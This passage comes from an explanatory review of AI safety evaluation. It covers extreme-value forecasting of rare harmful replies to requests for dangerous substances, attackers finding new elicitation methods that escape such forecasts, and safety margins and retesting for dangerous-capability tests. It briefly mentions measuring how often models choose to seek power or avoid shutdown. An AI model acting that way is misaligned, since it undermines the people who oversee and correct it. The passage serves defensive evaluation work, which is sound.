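Both calculations assume that future reports will arise in the same way as past ones. If users can't see what an agent did in the background, their reports will never mention it. A developer could collect a million reports, find no kind of failure that appears only once, and wrongly conclude that almost nothing remains undiscovered.

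### Forecasting the worst prompt from milder ones

A developer may be worried about a particular failure and want to know how likely some rare prompt is to cause it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate this even when the failure never occurs in testing. A prompt that the model almost always refuses may still have a small chance of producing dangerous instructions. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. They measure it for each prompt in a small test and look at how the highest values grow as the number of prompts increases.

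Their forecast uses extreme-value theory, the statistics of rare extremes such as record floods. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and assume that the highest scores form a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to a larger number of prompts, so −log p for the worst prompt shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

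Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks in size by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the worst of 10,000 has a probability of 10^−2.67, or about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 has 10^−1.78, or about 1.7%. A test of 1,000 prompts with one reply each would probably show no failures, but evaluators could still use the elicitation probabilities of those prompts to predict that the worst of 100,000 would work about once in 60 tries.

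Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the prompts. But the average error was about 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been very wrong.

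Most of these experiments measured the chance of one specific sentence, because calculating that takes little compute. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole replies and checked them for a keyword that suggested useful instructions. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any prompt would have more than a 50% chance of success. They also forecast how often models would choose to seek power or avoid being shut down, but only with artificial multiple-choice questions, which may be weak evidence of how an agent would act on real tasks.

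Besides the worst prompt, small risks across many prompts also matter because they add up. If 100,000 prompts each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of getting at least one is about 63%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a similar forecast for untested prompts, based on a more efficient way to estimate each prompt's risk.

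This improves on counting failures because it also draws information from prompts that haven't yet caused one. But it assumes that prompts in deployment will come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model.

A new elicitation method changes the distribution of prompts, so a forecast based on the old distribution may miss what the method finds. Suppose the worst of a million ordinary prompts has a 2% chance of success, and someone then discovers a way of rewriting prompts that gives nearly all of them a 50% chance. A perfect forecast for ordinary prompts could still have missed this. Similarly, a tester could not have learned from a large sample of text-davinci-002's direct answers how well it could do arithmetic if it wrote out the steps. The certified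 bounds for image classifiers cover attacks nobody has invented, but only because they limit in advance what an attacker may change.

### Safety margins, repeated tests and published weights

Davidson and colleagues recommend treating the result of a dangerous-capability test as a lower bound and adding a safety buffer. They cite a 2023 Anthropic policy that counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and a danger threshold as met if the model passed half the tasks. Protective measures would then begin before the model could do most of the work reliably.

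A developer could use compute-equivalent gain to choose the size of the margin. Suppose a tenfold increase in training computation adds 20 points on a hacking test, and the developer expects future methods to raise scores by at most as much as a fivefold increase would. The margin is then 20 × log₁₀5, or about 14 points, so a developer with a threshold of 70% should act at 56%. If future methods could match a 20-fold increase, the margin is about 26 points and the developer should act at 44%. Both multipliers are plausible given the past gains in the review, so the calculation is more useful for making a developer's assumptions explicit than for determining the right margin.

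Developers should test thoroughly even with the margin. A developer that stops testing at 2 million tokens when a model is still improving at 50 million will use up much of its margin on a gap it could have measured. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the point at which extra computation stops helping a model complete harder tasks. It is also trying to predict the results of large runs from runs that use less computation, which would make thorough testing practical for more models.

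If the developer retests the model after release, the margin has to cover only what methods might add before the next test. Suppose better methods usually add six points a year. With a test every six months, three points plus an allowance for error may be enough, while a developer that never retests would need 18 points after three years. A much better harness or a large fall in token prices is a good reason to retest early. When tokens are cheaper, more attackers can afford long attempts, even without any new method.

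A sudden large jump could still exceed the margin, and the developer would then have to restrict or suspend access. It can't restrict access to copies of published weights, so the margin for those models must cover every method anyone discovers while the copies remain useful.

Such improvements may also be cheap. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the computation to train GPT-4 cost around $50 million. Fine-tuning with 0.01% to 1% as much computation would cost $5,000 to $500,000, which many groups that could never train such a model could afford. Rules that apply only to large training runs would not cover this work. METR recommends a margin partly because thieves might improve a stolen model. A developer that intends to publish the weights of a very capable model should therefore first offer it through its own service and retest it for some time.

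The EU code requires state-of-the-art elicitation that matches what likely misusers could manage, and AISI's results help show what that means in practice. If an attacker can buy a 50-million-token attempt for about $10, a developer that tests hacking skills with far fewer tokens has not matched a likely misuser, unless it can show that the model's performance had already stopped improving by that point. For a model with published weights, likely misusers include people who will use methods that don't exist yet, which no developer can match in a test today.
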